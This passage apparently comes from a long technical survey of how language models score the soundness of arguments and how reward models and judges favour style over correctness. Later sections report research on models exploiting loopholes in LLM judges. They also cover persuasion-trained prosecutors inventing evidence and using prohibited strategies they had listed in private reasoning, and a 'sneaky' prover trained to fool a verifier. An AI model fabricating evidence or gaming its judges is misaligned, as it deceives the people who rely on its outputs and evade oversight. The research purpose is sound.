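| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Checking premises brought the models much closer to the human judges. Some of the rise in F1 may be an artifact of the metric, because more arguments fail when one false premise is enough to fail them, and F1 tends to be higher for more common faults. But kappa, which measures agreement on the five-point ratings, also at least roughly doubled for all four models.

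Even so, an F1 of 0.48 means that a model finds roughly half of the faulty arguments, and that roughly half of the arguments it flags are faulty. Agreement among the people was typically 0.49, where 1 is perfect, so the standard was also uncertain. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Simple factual claims are also easier to check than remarks about a research paper, and the model that checked such claims for Hackenburg's team agreed closely with professionals.

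A fact-checker with access to exam results could confirm that Northfield's marks rose. It could also search for the published report of the trial in Argument A, and finding none would expose the version in which the trial never happened. It would struggle to check whether the ban caused the rise, because the comparison needed to test this may not exist.

No source can settle a premise about values. Getting from "a ban would raise marks" to "we should ban phones" takes a premise such as "higher marks matter more than letting pupils keep their phones". In ReviewScore, people and models agreed least about bare assertions, and Ryu and colleagues traced 36% of those disagreements to assertions that were value-laden or gave no reason. A scorer can state the value premise, leave it to the reader to judge, and check the facts around it. The score then means the argument is sound for someone who accepts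 that value.

### How wording can still affect the result

Reconstruction removes much of what misleads ordinary scorers. A checker who reads "Northfield's marks rose after the ban" doesn't see the original argument's flattery of caring parents or any padding. But a language model has to read the original to reconstruct it, so these features may still influence the reconstruction. The model that checks a premise may also favour claims it already agrees with, as the judges in the ConvinceQA experiments did.

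Text from an interested party can also affect the checker. When Claude Sonnet 4 could read the authors' replies to reviewers, its F1 on arguments rose from 0.40 to 0.49. On bare assertions, its F1 fell from 0.22 to 0.13, although kappa rose. Ryu and colleagues suggest that the replies helped with the facts but also introduced the authors' bias.

Some automatic checks measure little besides wording. For *ExecRubrics* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote a program to score arguments on 14 dimensions of quality. The program's cogency test awards points for sufficient length and for words such as "because" and "therefore". A false premise that follows "because" would earn the same points as a true one, so a score labeled "cogency" does not guarantee that anyone has checked the reasons.

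### Combining uncertain premises

A checker will rarely be sure that a premise is true. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, asks what someone should then think about the conclusion of a valid argument. Adams and Levine (1975) had already stated probability logic's answer, which is that the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false.

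The proof is short. If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false. The probability that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being false, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. For premises with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, therefore,

P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)].

Suppose an argument has three premises with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. Their uncertainties are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.35, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.65. Two other common ways of combining the premises give higher numbers:

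| Rule | Result | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the summed uncertainties from 1 | 0.65 | The lowest possible probability that all three premises are true |
| Multiply the probabilities | 0.684 | The probability that all three are true, if they are independent |
| Take the weakest premise | 0.80 | The highest possible probability that all three are true |

Multiplying is also correct if the checker judges each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Scoring an argument by its weakest premise is correct only if the other premises are true whenever the weakest one is, so as a general rule it scores long arguments too high. None of these figures is the probability of the conclusion, which could be true for reasons outside the argument. That suits a soundness score, which concerns only the reasons given.

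Here are invented probabilities for the two phone-ban arguments:

| | Argument A | Argument B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated premise | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The ban was the cause | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| It would work here too | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Guaranteed probability of the conclusion | 0.75 | 0 |
| Product | 0.77 | 0.23 |

Argument A claims only that a ban would "probably" raise marks, and a guarantee of 0.75 supports that. Argument B's author expresses no doubt, but the uncertainties of its premises add up to more than 1, so they guarantee nothing. If Argument A's trial turned out to be invented, the probability of its stated premise would fall to about 0, and Argument A would have no guarantee either.

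The guarantee weakens as the number of premises grows. Eight premises at 0.95 guarantee only 0.60, and twenty guarantee nothing, although the product of their probabilities is 0.36. *Degradation in Probability Logic* describes this pattern more generally: more specific information can make the conclusion's probability less precise, until it could be anything from 0 to 1. An arguer who spells out every assumption could therefore score worse than one who combines them in one vague premise. To prevent this, the checker has to give the vague premise a probability that reflects everything it assumes.

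Mistakes by the checker add up in the same way. If it wrongly rejects 5% of true premises, independently, and every premise has to pass, it will reject about a third of arguments whose eight premises are all true. Ryu and colleagues also tried a weighted average of the premise scores, which is less sensitive to one mistake, but it improved agreement with people only slightly or made it worse. An average also lets several true but unimportant premises make up for a false one that the whole argument depends on.

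### Comparison with ordinary quality ratings

The evaluations of DeepA2, ReviewScore and GAAR don't compare scores based on checked premises with ordinary quality ratings of the same arguments, but two results are indirectly relevant to the question.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that ratings in the IBM collection by Gretz and colleagues can differ widely between arguments that make almost the same point. "Capital punishment is against god's will" scored 0.42, while an argument that capital punishment should not exist because only God decides who lives and dies scored 1.0. A method that reduced both to the same premises would score them alike. The difference may reflect the second argument's explicit conclusion, its style or the noise in ten people's votes. No fact-checker could verify the premise of either argument.

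Ryu and colleagues tested whether learning to reconstruct arguments helps a model predict ratings. They trained small Qwen3 models on GAAR's reconstructions before training them on other tasks:

| Task | 4B model, without and with reconstruction | 8B model, without and with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Argument quality (Habernal and Gurevych) | 92.4, 92.8 | 92.5, 92.9 |
| Persuasion on *ChangeMyView* | 53.8, 56.0 | 53.3, 56.7 |
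| Legal reasoning | 47.2, 58.5 | 54.7, 62.9 |

Reconstruction helped much more with legal reasoning than with predicting quality or persuasion. We would expect this if ratings depend largely on things other than logic, but the models also had little room to improve at predicting quality. A direct test would score the same arguments by reconstruction and by quality ratings, then examine the cases where the two scores disagree.

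### Fallacies that vary in strength

Calling an argument a fallacy because of its form treats every argument of that form as equally bad. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, examined the classic fallacies of arguing from a lack of contrary evidence, circular argument and slippery slope. Each has the same structure as arguments that people widely accept, so they concluded that the content is what makes the fallacious ones weak. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, developed this into a general theory in which argument strength is a matter of degree.

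The theory uses Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless, and a large ratio means it strongly supports the claim. One example is the argument that a drug is safe because tests found no harm. Suppose a harmful drug would show its effects in 20% of tests, and someone initially thinks the drug is equally likely to be harmful or safe. One clean test lowers the probability of harm from 50% to 44%, while 20 independent clean tests lower it to about 1%, even though the argument has the same form in both cases.

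Argument B also has some strength on this account. If marks soar in 30% of schools after a ban that works and in 20% after one that does nothing, Northfield's rise has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which should move someone from 50% to 60% confidence that bans work. Suppose the pattern in Argument A had a 20% chance of appearing if bans work. Its chance if they don't is 1 in 924, so the likelihood ratio is about 185.

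That figure is based on the assumption that the trial was reported truthfully. If one arguer in twenty would invent such a result regardless of the truth, the ratio falls to about 4.7, because invention becomes a much more likely explanation than chance. Checking that the trial took place is therefore more useful than enlarging it.

The likelihood ratio doesn't include the reader's initial opinion of the claim, so a supporter and an opponent of phone bans can agree on how strong an argument is. It also fits the idea that a sound argument's conclusion is no stronger than its evidence supports. Argument B would have been sound if its author had written only that Northfield's marks offer slight evidence for a ban.

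But someone has to supply the probabilities, and a language model biased towards a conclusion may overestimate how well the evidence fits it. For many policy arguments, nobody has measured how often the evidence would appear if the claim were false. The Bayesian score then depends on the same plausibility judgment used to assess the connecting premise in a reconstruction, although it shows how much that judgment affects the result.

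## Testing scorers on matched sound and unsound arguments

Developers need to test how closely a scorer's results follow soundness, whether it reconstructs premises or simply grades the text. They usually compare its scores with human ratings of the same arguments, but agreement can't settle the question because the sounder argument is often also better written.

Suppose people have voted on 100 pairs of arguments. In 90 pairs, one argument is both sounder and more fluent, and voters choose it. In the other ten, the sounder argument is less fluent, and voters choose it six times. A scorer that responds only to soundness agrees with the voters on 96 pairs, and one that responds only to fluency agrees on 94. The scorers disagree on all ten pairs that distinguish them, but a two-point difference in agreement looks like noise.

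### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a remedy for a similar problem in other language tasks, where models were doing well on standard tests by using shortcuts. In one collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appeared when one sentence implied the other, so a model could rule out implication from a single word. To make a contrast set, an expert writes a few copies of an existing test item, with small edits that change the right answer. Most of the wording stays the same, so a model that relies on a shortcut fails.

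One task was to decide whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. The statement that school uniforms emphasise social divisions opposes the claim that uniforms should be worn at school. If an expert changes "worn" to "banned", the statement supports the claim. A model got 90.3% of the original items right and 85.7% of the edited ones. Its contrast consistency, the share of sets in which it got the original and every edited version right, was 78.8%. On questions about numbers and events in a passage, another model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and its consistency was only 39%. In the four tasks where the researchers checked, people who had not written the edits did nearly as well on edited items as on originals, so the edited items weren't simply harder.

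Gardner and colleagues advise experts not to look at a model's answers while writing a contrast set, because doing so would bias the set towards that model's quirks. They also warn that a contrast set can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model is reliable, since nobody can write every possible variation.

### A two-by-two set for the phone ban

To compare the influence of soundness with that of fluency, a test needs edits that change the soundness and edits that change only the style. Combining them gives four versions of the argument for a phone ban:

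| | Plain | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | Twelve schools like ours drew lots to decide which six would ban phones for a year. Marks rose more in the schools with the ban, so a ban would probably raise marks here. | Twelve schools like ours drew lots for a phone ban, and the six that got it watched their marks pull ahead. Give our children their attention back, and their marks will probably climb too. |
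| **Unsound** | A school called Northfield decided to ban phones. Marks there rose steeply in the year after the ban began, so a ban here would probably raise marks at our school too. | Northfield banned phones, and the very next year its marks soared. That is what happens when we give children their attention back, and our own marks will probably climb too. |

All four versions are 30 to 34 words long and conclude that marks will "probably" rise. The last version leaves out Argument B's remark about parents who care. That remark is both a rhetorical device and a fault, so no sound version could include it.

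Suppose a scorer rates the four versions from 1 to 10:

| | Plain | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | 5 | 7 |
| **Unsound** | 3 | 6 |

Four measures describe the result, each averaged over many such sets in a real test:

- **Pair accuracy** is how often the sound version beats the unsound one in the same style. Here it does so both times.
- **Crossed-pair accuracy** is how often the sound plain version beats the unsound fluent one. Here it loses, 5 to 6.
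- **The soundness effect** is the average gain from being sound, [(5 − 3) + (7 − 6)] / 2 = 1.5.
- **The fluency effect** is the average gain from being fluent, [(7 − 5) + (6 − 3)] / 2 = 2.5.

Within a set, the score of the sound plain version minus that of the unsound fluent one always equals the soundness effect minus the fluency effect, which here is 1.5 − 2.5 = −1. A scorer ranks this crossed pair correctly only when soundness affects its scores more than fluency does. This scorer ranks the pair wrongly, yet it would look perfect if a developer reported only pair accuracy.

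Average effects aren't enough either. If the unsound, fluent version scores 1 point higher than the sound, less fluent one in 60 sets and 3 points lower in 40, the average soundness effect is 0.6 points larger than the average fluency effect, but the scorer gets 60% of these crossed pairs wrong.

The soundness gap in the example is also smaller in the fluent versions (1 point) than in the plain ones (2 points). If that held across many sets, it would suggest that fluent wording hides faults as well as adding appeal. The experiments on emotional fallacies left open whether it does.

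### How many sets a test needs

The table gives the approximate half-width of a 95% confidence interval, assuming that crossed-pair accuracy is near 50% and that the soundness effect varies between sets with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Number of sets | Crossed-pair accuracy | Soundness effect |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 percentage points | ±0.8 points |
| 100 | ±10 | ±0.4 |
| 400 | ±5 | ±0.2 |

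About 100 sets are enough to show that a scorer gets most crossed pairs badly wrong. A developer needs about 200 sets to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a scorer that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses. Perfect results on small tests can also mislead, because a scorer that gets 20 out of 20 right could still have a true accuracy of 84%.

The versions in a set share a topic, so the calculation should treat each set, not each pair, as an independent unit. When two scorers are tested on the same sets, only the sets on which they disagree help show which is better. If one scorer is right and the other wrong on six sets, and the reverse never happens, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

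Gardner's experts usually spent one to three minutes on each edit, but about 15 on each edit for sentence parsing. At 3 to 15 minutes each, the 600 rewrites for 200 argument sets would take 30 to 150 hours, not counting time to check them.

### Existing collections

No existing collection of arguments has all four versions. The LOGIC corpus, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2022, has about 2,400 short fallacies of 13 types, mostly from teaching websites. It is useful for testing whether a model can name a fallacy, but it has no matched sound versions of the fallacies. LoFa, which tests whether fallacies change a model's answers, also lacks matched sound versions.

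A newer set comes from simulated United States Supreme Court hearings. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models playing the justices would notice bad reasoning. GPT-4o wrote 176 replies for the lawyers, each with one of ten flaws, such as confusing correlation with causation or generalising from a poor sample. People reviewed every reply and a written explanation of its error. Another model then decided whether the simulated justice had challenged that error.

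The best simulators caught more than 80% of the errors for seven of the ten flaws. All of them struggled with poor samples and with confusions between percentages and absolute numbers. Human raters were also lenient towards hasty generalisations in the study by Nahar and colleagues. With an average of about 18 replies per flaw, each of these rates is uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way.

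The test also penalizes only missed errors, so a simulated justice that objected to every reply, sound or not, would get a perfect score. Instructions to call out even the smallest logical errors raised the catch rate, but there is no way to tell how much of the gain came from indiscriminate objections. The simulators didn't object to everything, though. When a lawyer suddenly argued for the other side, they challenged it less than 10% of the time.

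FallacyFix pairs fallacies with repaired versions. Goffredo, Dore and colleagues (2025), in *DISPUTool 3.0*, took 747 fallacious passages from American presidential debates and removed what made them manipulative. They used the pairs to train a small Llama model, which rewrites fallacies in their online tool for analysing debates.

The repairs mostly change the style. Of the 747 passages, 56% are examples of loaded language, and another 20% are appeals to patriotism. In one passage, a candidate says he put his career on the line because he believes the future of America is on the line, and the repair deletes the sentence. A scorer that gives higher scores to the repaired versions may therefore only be rewarding calm prose. The collection has no examples of false cause, the main fault in Argument B. Repairing that argument would require new evidence from comparable schools or a weaker conclusion,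 not just deleting emotional words. Seventeen people rated 15 repairs written by models and gave them 4.17 out of 5 for suitability but 3.76 for cogency.

### Style against correctness in reward models

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the closest existing design, and tests whether reward models prefer correct answers or attractive ones. It contains right and wrong answers to questions in general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of them, so a reward model couldn't pick the right answer by favouring a stronger model's writing. For general knowledge, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked both versions. The paper's text gives the number of questions kept after this process as 183 of 519, but a table gives 129. The researchers checked mathematics answers against answer keys and code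 with automatic tests.

GPT-4o then put each answer into three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with headings and bullet points. This gives nine comparisons for each question, which Liu's team grouped by whether the right answer had the more elaborate style, the same style or the less elaborate one. The last group corresponds to the crossed pair. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which four of the reward models chose the right answer:

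| Reward model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the highest overall average, but it did worse than chance when the wrong answer looked better. In mathematics, it chose the right answer in only 28.4% of such cases. SOLAR had the opposite bias, so its high score in the last column partly reflects a preference for short answers. Developers therefore need to report results both for cases where the wrong answer looks better and for cases where the right answer does. Otherwise, they may mistake a bias against polished answers for attention to substance.

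In one example, correctness had little effect on a reward model's scores. The model gave 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead. It gave 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer wrong copy.

These results date from October 2024, and newer reward models may do better. Liu and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict how well language models perform after training with the reward models. Across language models trained with four of the reward models, the scores correlated at 0.55 with performance on mathematics, programming and safety tasks, but the correlation wasn't statistically significant. The benchmark tests whether answers are correct, not whether reasons support a conclusion, so a good score doesn't show that a model can judge arguments.

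### Problems with rewritten arguments

Rewriting an argument usually changes more than the fault. In the detective debates, for example, the opponents' replies no longer fitted the rewritten speeches. In the general knowledge part of RM-Bench, the long wrong answers averaged 406 tokens and the long right ones 351, so even the "same style" comparisons gave the wrong answer a slight advantage with any reward model that scores longer answers higher. The phone-ban set has a similar weakness, since a scorer may rate an argument higher just because it cites twelve schools instead of one. A tighter edit would keep the twelve schools but let each one choose whether to ban phones, so that the ambitious schools could be the ones that opt in.

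Fallacies that a model writes on request also tend to be too obvious. In one of the court replies, the lawyer says that because his client belongs to a majority group, "she will always face discrimination", a claim that few real lawyers would make. A scorer that catches it may still miss a subtle version. Developers can check whether the fallacies are too obvious by giving the arguments to experts without labels, and by training a simple program to tell sound arguments from unsound ones using only their length and individual words. If the program succeeds, a scorer could do the same without evaluating the reasoning.

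The same weakness lets developers train a scorer to pass the test without learning to judge soundness. If "drew lots" appears only in sound arguments, a scorer trained on them can learn to reward the phrase. A better collection would include arguments in which schools drew lots for something irrelevant, such as the order of inspections, and then chose for themselves whether to ban phones. Developers should also keep some sets secret and write new ones regularly, particularly if they train on pairs of sound and fallacious arguments.

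### Predicting which errors training will exploit

A matched test can show that a scorer has a weakness, but a model in training can only exploit a weakness that it happens to stumble on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one that would be. They studied language model judges that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the correct answer, and 14 known patterns of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept. Before training, they measured two things for each pattern:

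- *p*, how often the starting model produces it;
- *a*, how often the judge accepts it as correct.

The model writes 256 answers in each training step, so a pattern's "exposure", the number of rewards it can expect per step, is

exposure = 256 × *p* × *a*.

A pattern that the model produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 40% of the time has an exposure of 4.1. A pattern that the model produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. The model should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is worse at spotting the second.

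The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, against seven judges. It hardly ever produced the patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so they first taught it the patterns by mixing them into its training examples at different rates. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while predictions based only on the judge's acceptance rate were correct in 6 and those based only on the model's own habits were correct in 2. Ten more runs tested predictions recorded beforehand. Predictions based on exposure were correct in three of the four runs in which the researchers blocked one pattern, and in all six runs with only two patterns.

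In the run where the prediction failed, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the model's ordinary answers 26% of the time, so the pattern offered almost no advantage. Problem difficulty mattered for the same reason. Training compared each answer with seven others to the same problem. If the judge accepted a share *q* of the eight, each accepted answer earned a relative reward of √(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*), which is about 1.9 when *q* is 20% and 0.7 when it is 64%. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where honest answers seldom succeeded.

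A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited one judge in all three runs, although that judge was right 97.9% of the time on the standard test. It exploited a less accurate judge (93.3%) in only one run.

The method predicts only the first pattern, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more readily took over later. Lyu and colleagues also had to know the patterns in advance and raise their frequency artificially. They tested one small model on mathematics answers.

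Developers could adapt the idea to arguments by sampling what a generator writes about phone bans before training. They could count how often it generalises from one school or invents a trial, and compare the scores of those arguments with the generator's average score on the topic. A scorer might reward an invented trial far more than a hasty generalisation, but training would probably reinforce the generalisation first if the generator writes it two hundred times as often.

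## Separate rewards for logic and persuasion

When a single quality score serves as the reward, extra appeal can make up for weak reasoning. Developers can instead score cogency and effectiveness separately and combine them by a rule they state in advance. The rule shows how much logic they are willing to give up for persuasion.

### Three ways to combine two scores

Suppose two scorers grade the phone-ban arguments from 0 to 1. Argument A gets 0.9 for cogency and 0.5 for effectiveness, and Argument B gets 0.3 and 0.9.

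| Rule | Argument A | Argument B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency + effectiveness | 1.4 | 1.2 | A |
| Cogency + 2 × effectiveness | 1.9 | 2.1 | B |
| Effectiveness, if cogency is at least 0.6 | 0.5 | Excluded | A |

With a weighted sum, B wins whenever the weight on effectiveness is more than 1.5 times the weight on cogency. A floor on cogency excludes B whatever the weights are. But this rule ignores differences in cogency above the floor, so an argument that scores 0.61 for cogency and 0.6 for effectiveness would beat A. A developer who also wants to reward cogency above the floor can apply the floor first and then use a weighted sum.

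To train a generator, the developer has to apply the floor to everything it writes. One way is a constrained optimisation:

maximise E[effectiveness] subject to E[cogency] ≥ 0.6,

where E is the average over the generator's arguments. Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so the usual method adds the constraint to the reward with a multiplier, λ, that can't be negative:

reward = effectiveness + λ × (cogency − 0.6).

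After each training step, the program updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (0.6 − average cogency)),

where η is a small step size. If average cogency is below 0.6, λ rises and cogency counts for more in the next step. If it is above 0.6, λ falls. The developer chooses the floor, and the program searches for the weight that enforces it.

If a generator can write only Argument A or Argument B, it learns to write B every time when the multiplier λ is 0, and average cogency is 0.3. The multiplier then rises to 2/3, where both arguments earn a reward of 0.7. The best the generator can do within the constraint is to write each argument half the time, which gives an average cogency of 0.6 and an average effectiveness of 0.7. The multiplier is also the rate at which average effectiveness falls as the cogency floor rises, so raising the floor by 0.06 would lower average effectiveness by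 0.04.

Half of this generator's arguments are still unsound, because a floor on the average lets good arguments make up for bad ones. A stricter constraint would limit the share of arguments that score below 0.6, for example to 1%. The same kind of multiplier can enforce it.

### Whether scorers can tell logic from persuasion

A cogency floor is useful only if the cogency score measures something other than effectiveness. If real cogency and effectiveness influenced the score equally, B would score 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6 and meet the floor.

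Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested 12 open-weight models with 7 to 104 billion parameters. The models compared 13,952 pairs of arguments on 20 debate topics and chose the one that was logically, rhetorically or dialectically stronger, with ties allowed. These correspond to cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness. The researchers checked the answers against those of crowd workers, not experts, and only one worker had judged each pair. Llama-70B, with three worked examples in its instructions, agreed best with the workers:

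| Dimension | Llama-70B agrees with the workers | Always choosing the first argument agrees | Correlation of Llama-70B's scores with the workers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 53.0% | 48.3% | 0.47 |
| Rhetoric | 52.8% | 45.6% | 0.48 |
| Dialectic | 53.0% | 46.8% | 0.47 |

The paper describes the agreement as moderate because Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.49. That figure looks too high. Always choosing the first argument should give a kappa of 0, but the paper reports 0.41 to 0.44 for that strategy. A rough recalculation from the percentages puts Llama-70B nearer 0.2.

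The nearly identical results for the three dimensions could mean that the model judges them equally well, or that the model and the workers recorded one general impression three times, as Wachsmuth and colleagues' experts may have done twice. Ocampo and colleagues acknowledge that they never told the models to ignore the other dimensions when rating one, and that a model might rate an argument's logic by how confidently it is phrased. Instructions that listed the criteria for each dimension, such as whether the premises are sufficient, didn't generally improve agreement.

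A better check would use the two-by-two sets from the previous section. If a scorer separates the dimensions, its cogency score should change when the evidence changes and stay the same when only the style changes. Agreement with human ratings can't show this separation if the human ratings also mix the dimensions.

The same problem affects reward models. Suppose a developer has the same raters score arguments for cogency and effectiveness, then trains a reward model on each set of scores. In the experts' ratings, the two scores correlated at 0.81, so effectiveness accounts for about two thirds of the variation in cogency. The rest includes rater inconsistency as well as real differences in logic. A reward model trained on such cogency scores could learn mostly what raters like, and the floor would then act as a second persuasion reward.

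More raters of the same kind would not solve this. Developers need cogency labels that don't depend on a reader's overall impression, such as labels based on checked premises, known answers or deliberately inserted faults.

### Training on pairs of sound and fallacious arguments

In *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024) describe an early method that bases its labels on deliberate faults. They started with 1,968 short arguments from an existing collection and had ChatGPT write four fallacious counterparts to each, drawing on 13 types of fallacy. This produced 7,872 pairs, each with a preferred argument and a fallacious one.

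They first trained two small models, Llama-2 and Mistral, to imitate the original arguments. They then trained them on the pairs with a preference loss, which favours the better argument in each pair. Their own addition, fallacy-informed preference optimisation, also makes the model identify the fallacy:

total loss = preference loss − β × average of [*w*₀ log P(no fallacy | good argument) + *w*ₖ log P(type *k* | fallacious argument)].

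Here β sets the strength of the addition, *k* is the fallacy type in the pair, and P is the probability that a small classifier attached to the model assigns to the correct label. The weight *w*ₖ is the share of pairs with that fallacy type, and *w*₀ is the smallest of these shares, so mistakes about common fallacies are penalized most.

The models then wrote arguments on 400 test items, and GPT-4 looked for fallacies:

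| Model and training | Any fallacy | Hasty generalisation | All other fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, imitation only | 34.5% | 27.5% | 7% |
| Llama-2, preference loss | 28% | 19.25% | 8.75% |
| Llama-2, with fallacy types | 17% | 7% | 10% |
| Mistral, imitation only | 32.5% | 23% | 9.5% |
| Mistral, preference loss | 30% | 22.25% | 7.75% |
| Mistral, with fallacy types | 19.5% | 9.5% | 10% |

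The whole improvement came from a drop in hasty generalisation, the most common fallacy in the training pairs and so the most heavily weighted. Other fallacies became slightly more common, and appeals to emotion more than doubled in both models, from about 1% to 2.5% or 3%. When the researchers gave every type of fallacy the same weight, the fallacy rate was 29% instead of 17%.

The gain carried over only partly to other debates. On 100 topics from a different collection, Llama-2's fallacy rate was 58% after imitation and 45% after the full method. The drop came mostly from fewer irrelevant arguments, while hasty generalisations didn't become rarer (17% and 18%). Instructions also reduced fallacies without any training. In a test on 100 topics, the untrained Llama-2's rate fell from 55% to 21% when it was given definitions of fallacies and told to avoid them.

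The better logic did not make the arguments less appealing. In a comparison of 200 pairs, people preferred the full method's argument 46% of the time and the imitation-only one 23% of the time. But they were asked to favour the argument that most clearly addressed the topic and stance, so their preferences don't measure persuasion.

The arguments in the training collection are only 5 to 20 words long, which leaves little room for evidence, and a model could avoid a hasty generalisation by claiming less. The fallacy rates also depend on GPT-4's judgment. A majority of human judges agreed with GPT-4 in 95.5% of cases, but they saw its answer first and only had to agree or disagree, which probably raised the figure. When Mouchel and colleagues classified 200 arguments themselves, they found irrelevant arguments more often than GPT-4 did.

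This method also has no separate reward for persuading anyone. It supplies a logic signal that a developer could combine with one.

### Adding penalties to a persuasion reward

Wei and colleagues, whose Old Bailey prosecutors learned to invent evidence, tried to combine the two. They define aligned persuasion as the largest shift in the juror's belief that keeps an alignment score above a minimum, which has the same form as the cogency floor. In their experiments, however, they subtracted a fixed 0.3 from the original reward for each misaligned strategy instead of using a floor with an adjustable multiplier.

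They compared this penalty with two gentler measures. The first, guidance, adds definitions of the 31 permitted strategies and the 11 misaligned ones to the prosecutor's instructions. The second, clean demonstrations, has the generator imitate 614 prosecutions without any misaligned strategy before reinforcement learning. Either the generator itself or the stronger GPT-5.4-mini wrote these prosecutions. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B against the stubborn juror, and every row includes guidance.

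| Measure | Change in misaligned strategies per case (4B, 8B) | Gain in persuasion (4B, 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance alone, before reinforcement learning | −6.2%, −13.8% | |
| Own demonstrations, before reinforcement learning | −19.2%, −27.2% | |
| GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations, before reinforcement learning | −45.1%, −16.4% | |
| Penalty, after 200 steps | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations and penalty, after 200 steps | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

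Despite guidance and demonstrations, the generators soon went back to misaligned strategies once the researchers rewarded only the shift in belief. Sometimes a generator correctly listed the prohibited strategies in its private reasoning, then used them in its speech anyway.

The penalty's effect lasted longer, but it reduced the gains in persuasion. Without the penalty, training raised the juror's shift in belief by about 76% for the smaller generator and 132% for the larger one, compared with 26% to 49% when the penalty was used. Demonstrations from the stronger model made this loss smaller, probably because they included persuasive speeches that the generator would rarely have written itself. The best combinations balanced persuasion and alignment about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 did.

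The penalty mainly reduced coercion, such as telling the juror what to conclude. It had less effect on invented and distorted evidence, so the remaining misconduct is the kind that matters most for soundness. This may be partly because the penalty subtracts 0.3 for each strategy once per case, however often the prosecutor uses it. After one invented witness, inventing five more adds no penalty. A penalty for each false claim would count the later ones too.

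The generators' misconduct seems to depend more on the reward than on whether they can recognize fabrications. Training them to detect fabrications hardly reduced misconduct. This was a fair test of whether ignorance was the problem, because the true and false evidence was similar in length and style, so superficial clues wouldn't give away the answer, and the generators became almost perfect at telling the two apart. Penalties reduced misconduct without making the generators noticeably better at detection.

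The same model played the juror, assigned the penalties and counted the misaligned strategies afterwards, so part of the improvement could come from generators learning to write misconduct that this model overlooks. Human checkers agreed with 95% of the model's verdicts on 30 cases, half from penalised generators, which makes this less likely. But the checkers reviewed the model's answers instead of judging the cases independently, and the penalised generators in their sample had trained for 100 steps, not 200.

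### Rewarding reasoning that a weaker model can check

In prover–verifier games, the logic signal comes from known answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, worked with school mathematics problems at OpenAI. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each is correct. Training alternates between them:

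1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from all earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives one of two roles at random. The "helpful" prover has to write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover has to write a wrong one that does.

Under this reward, a correct solution in the helpful role always earns more than a wrong one, however persuasive the wrong one is. The verifier's score matters only when comparing solutions that fit the role.

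The goal is a helpful prover and a verifier that together have two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness, in the sense used for proof systems, is a property of the verifier, not of an argument, and means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution.

Rewarding the prover only for correct answers made it accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check. In the game, the verifier became harder to fool. People became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only the small verifier had taken part in training, but worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. The same model plays both provers, so, as with debate training, the released model has been trained to mislead.

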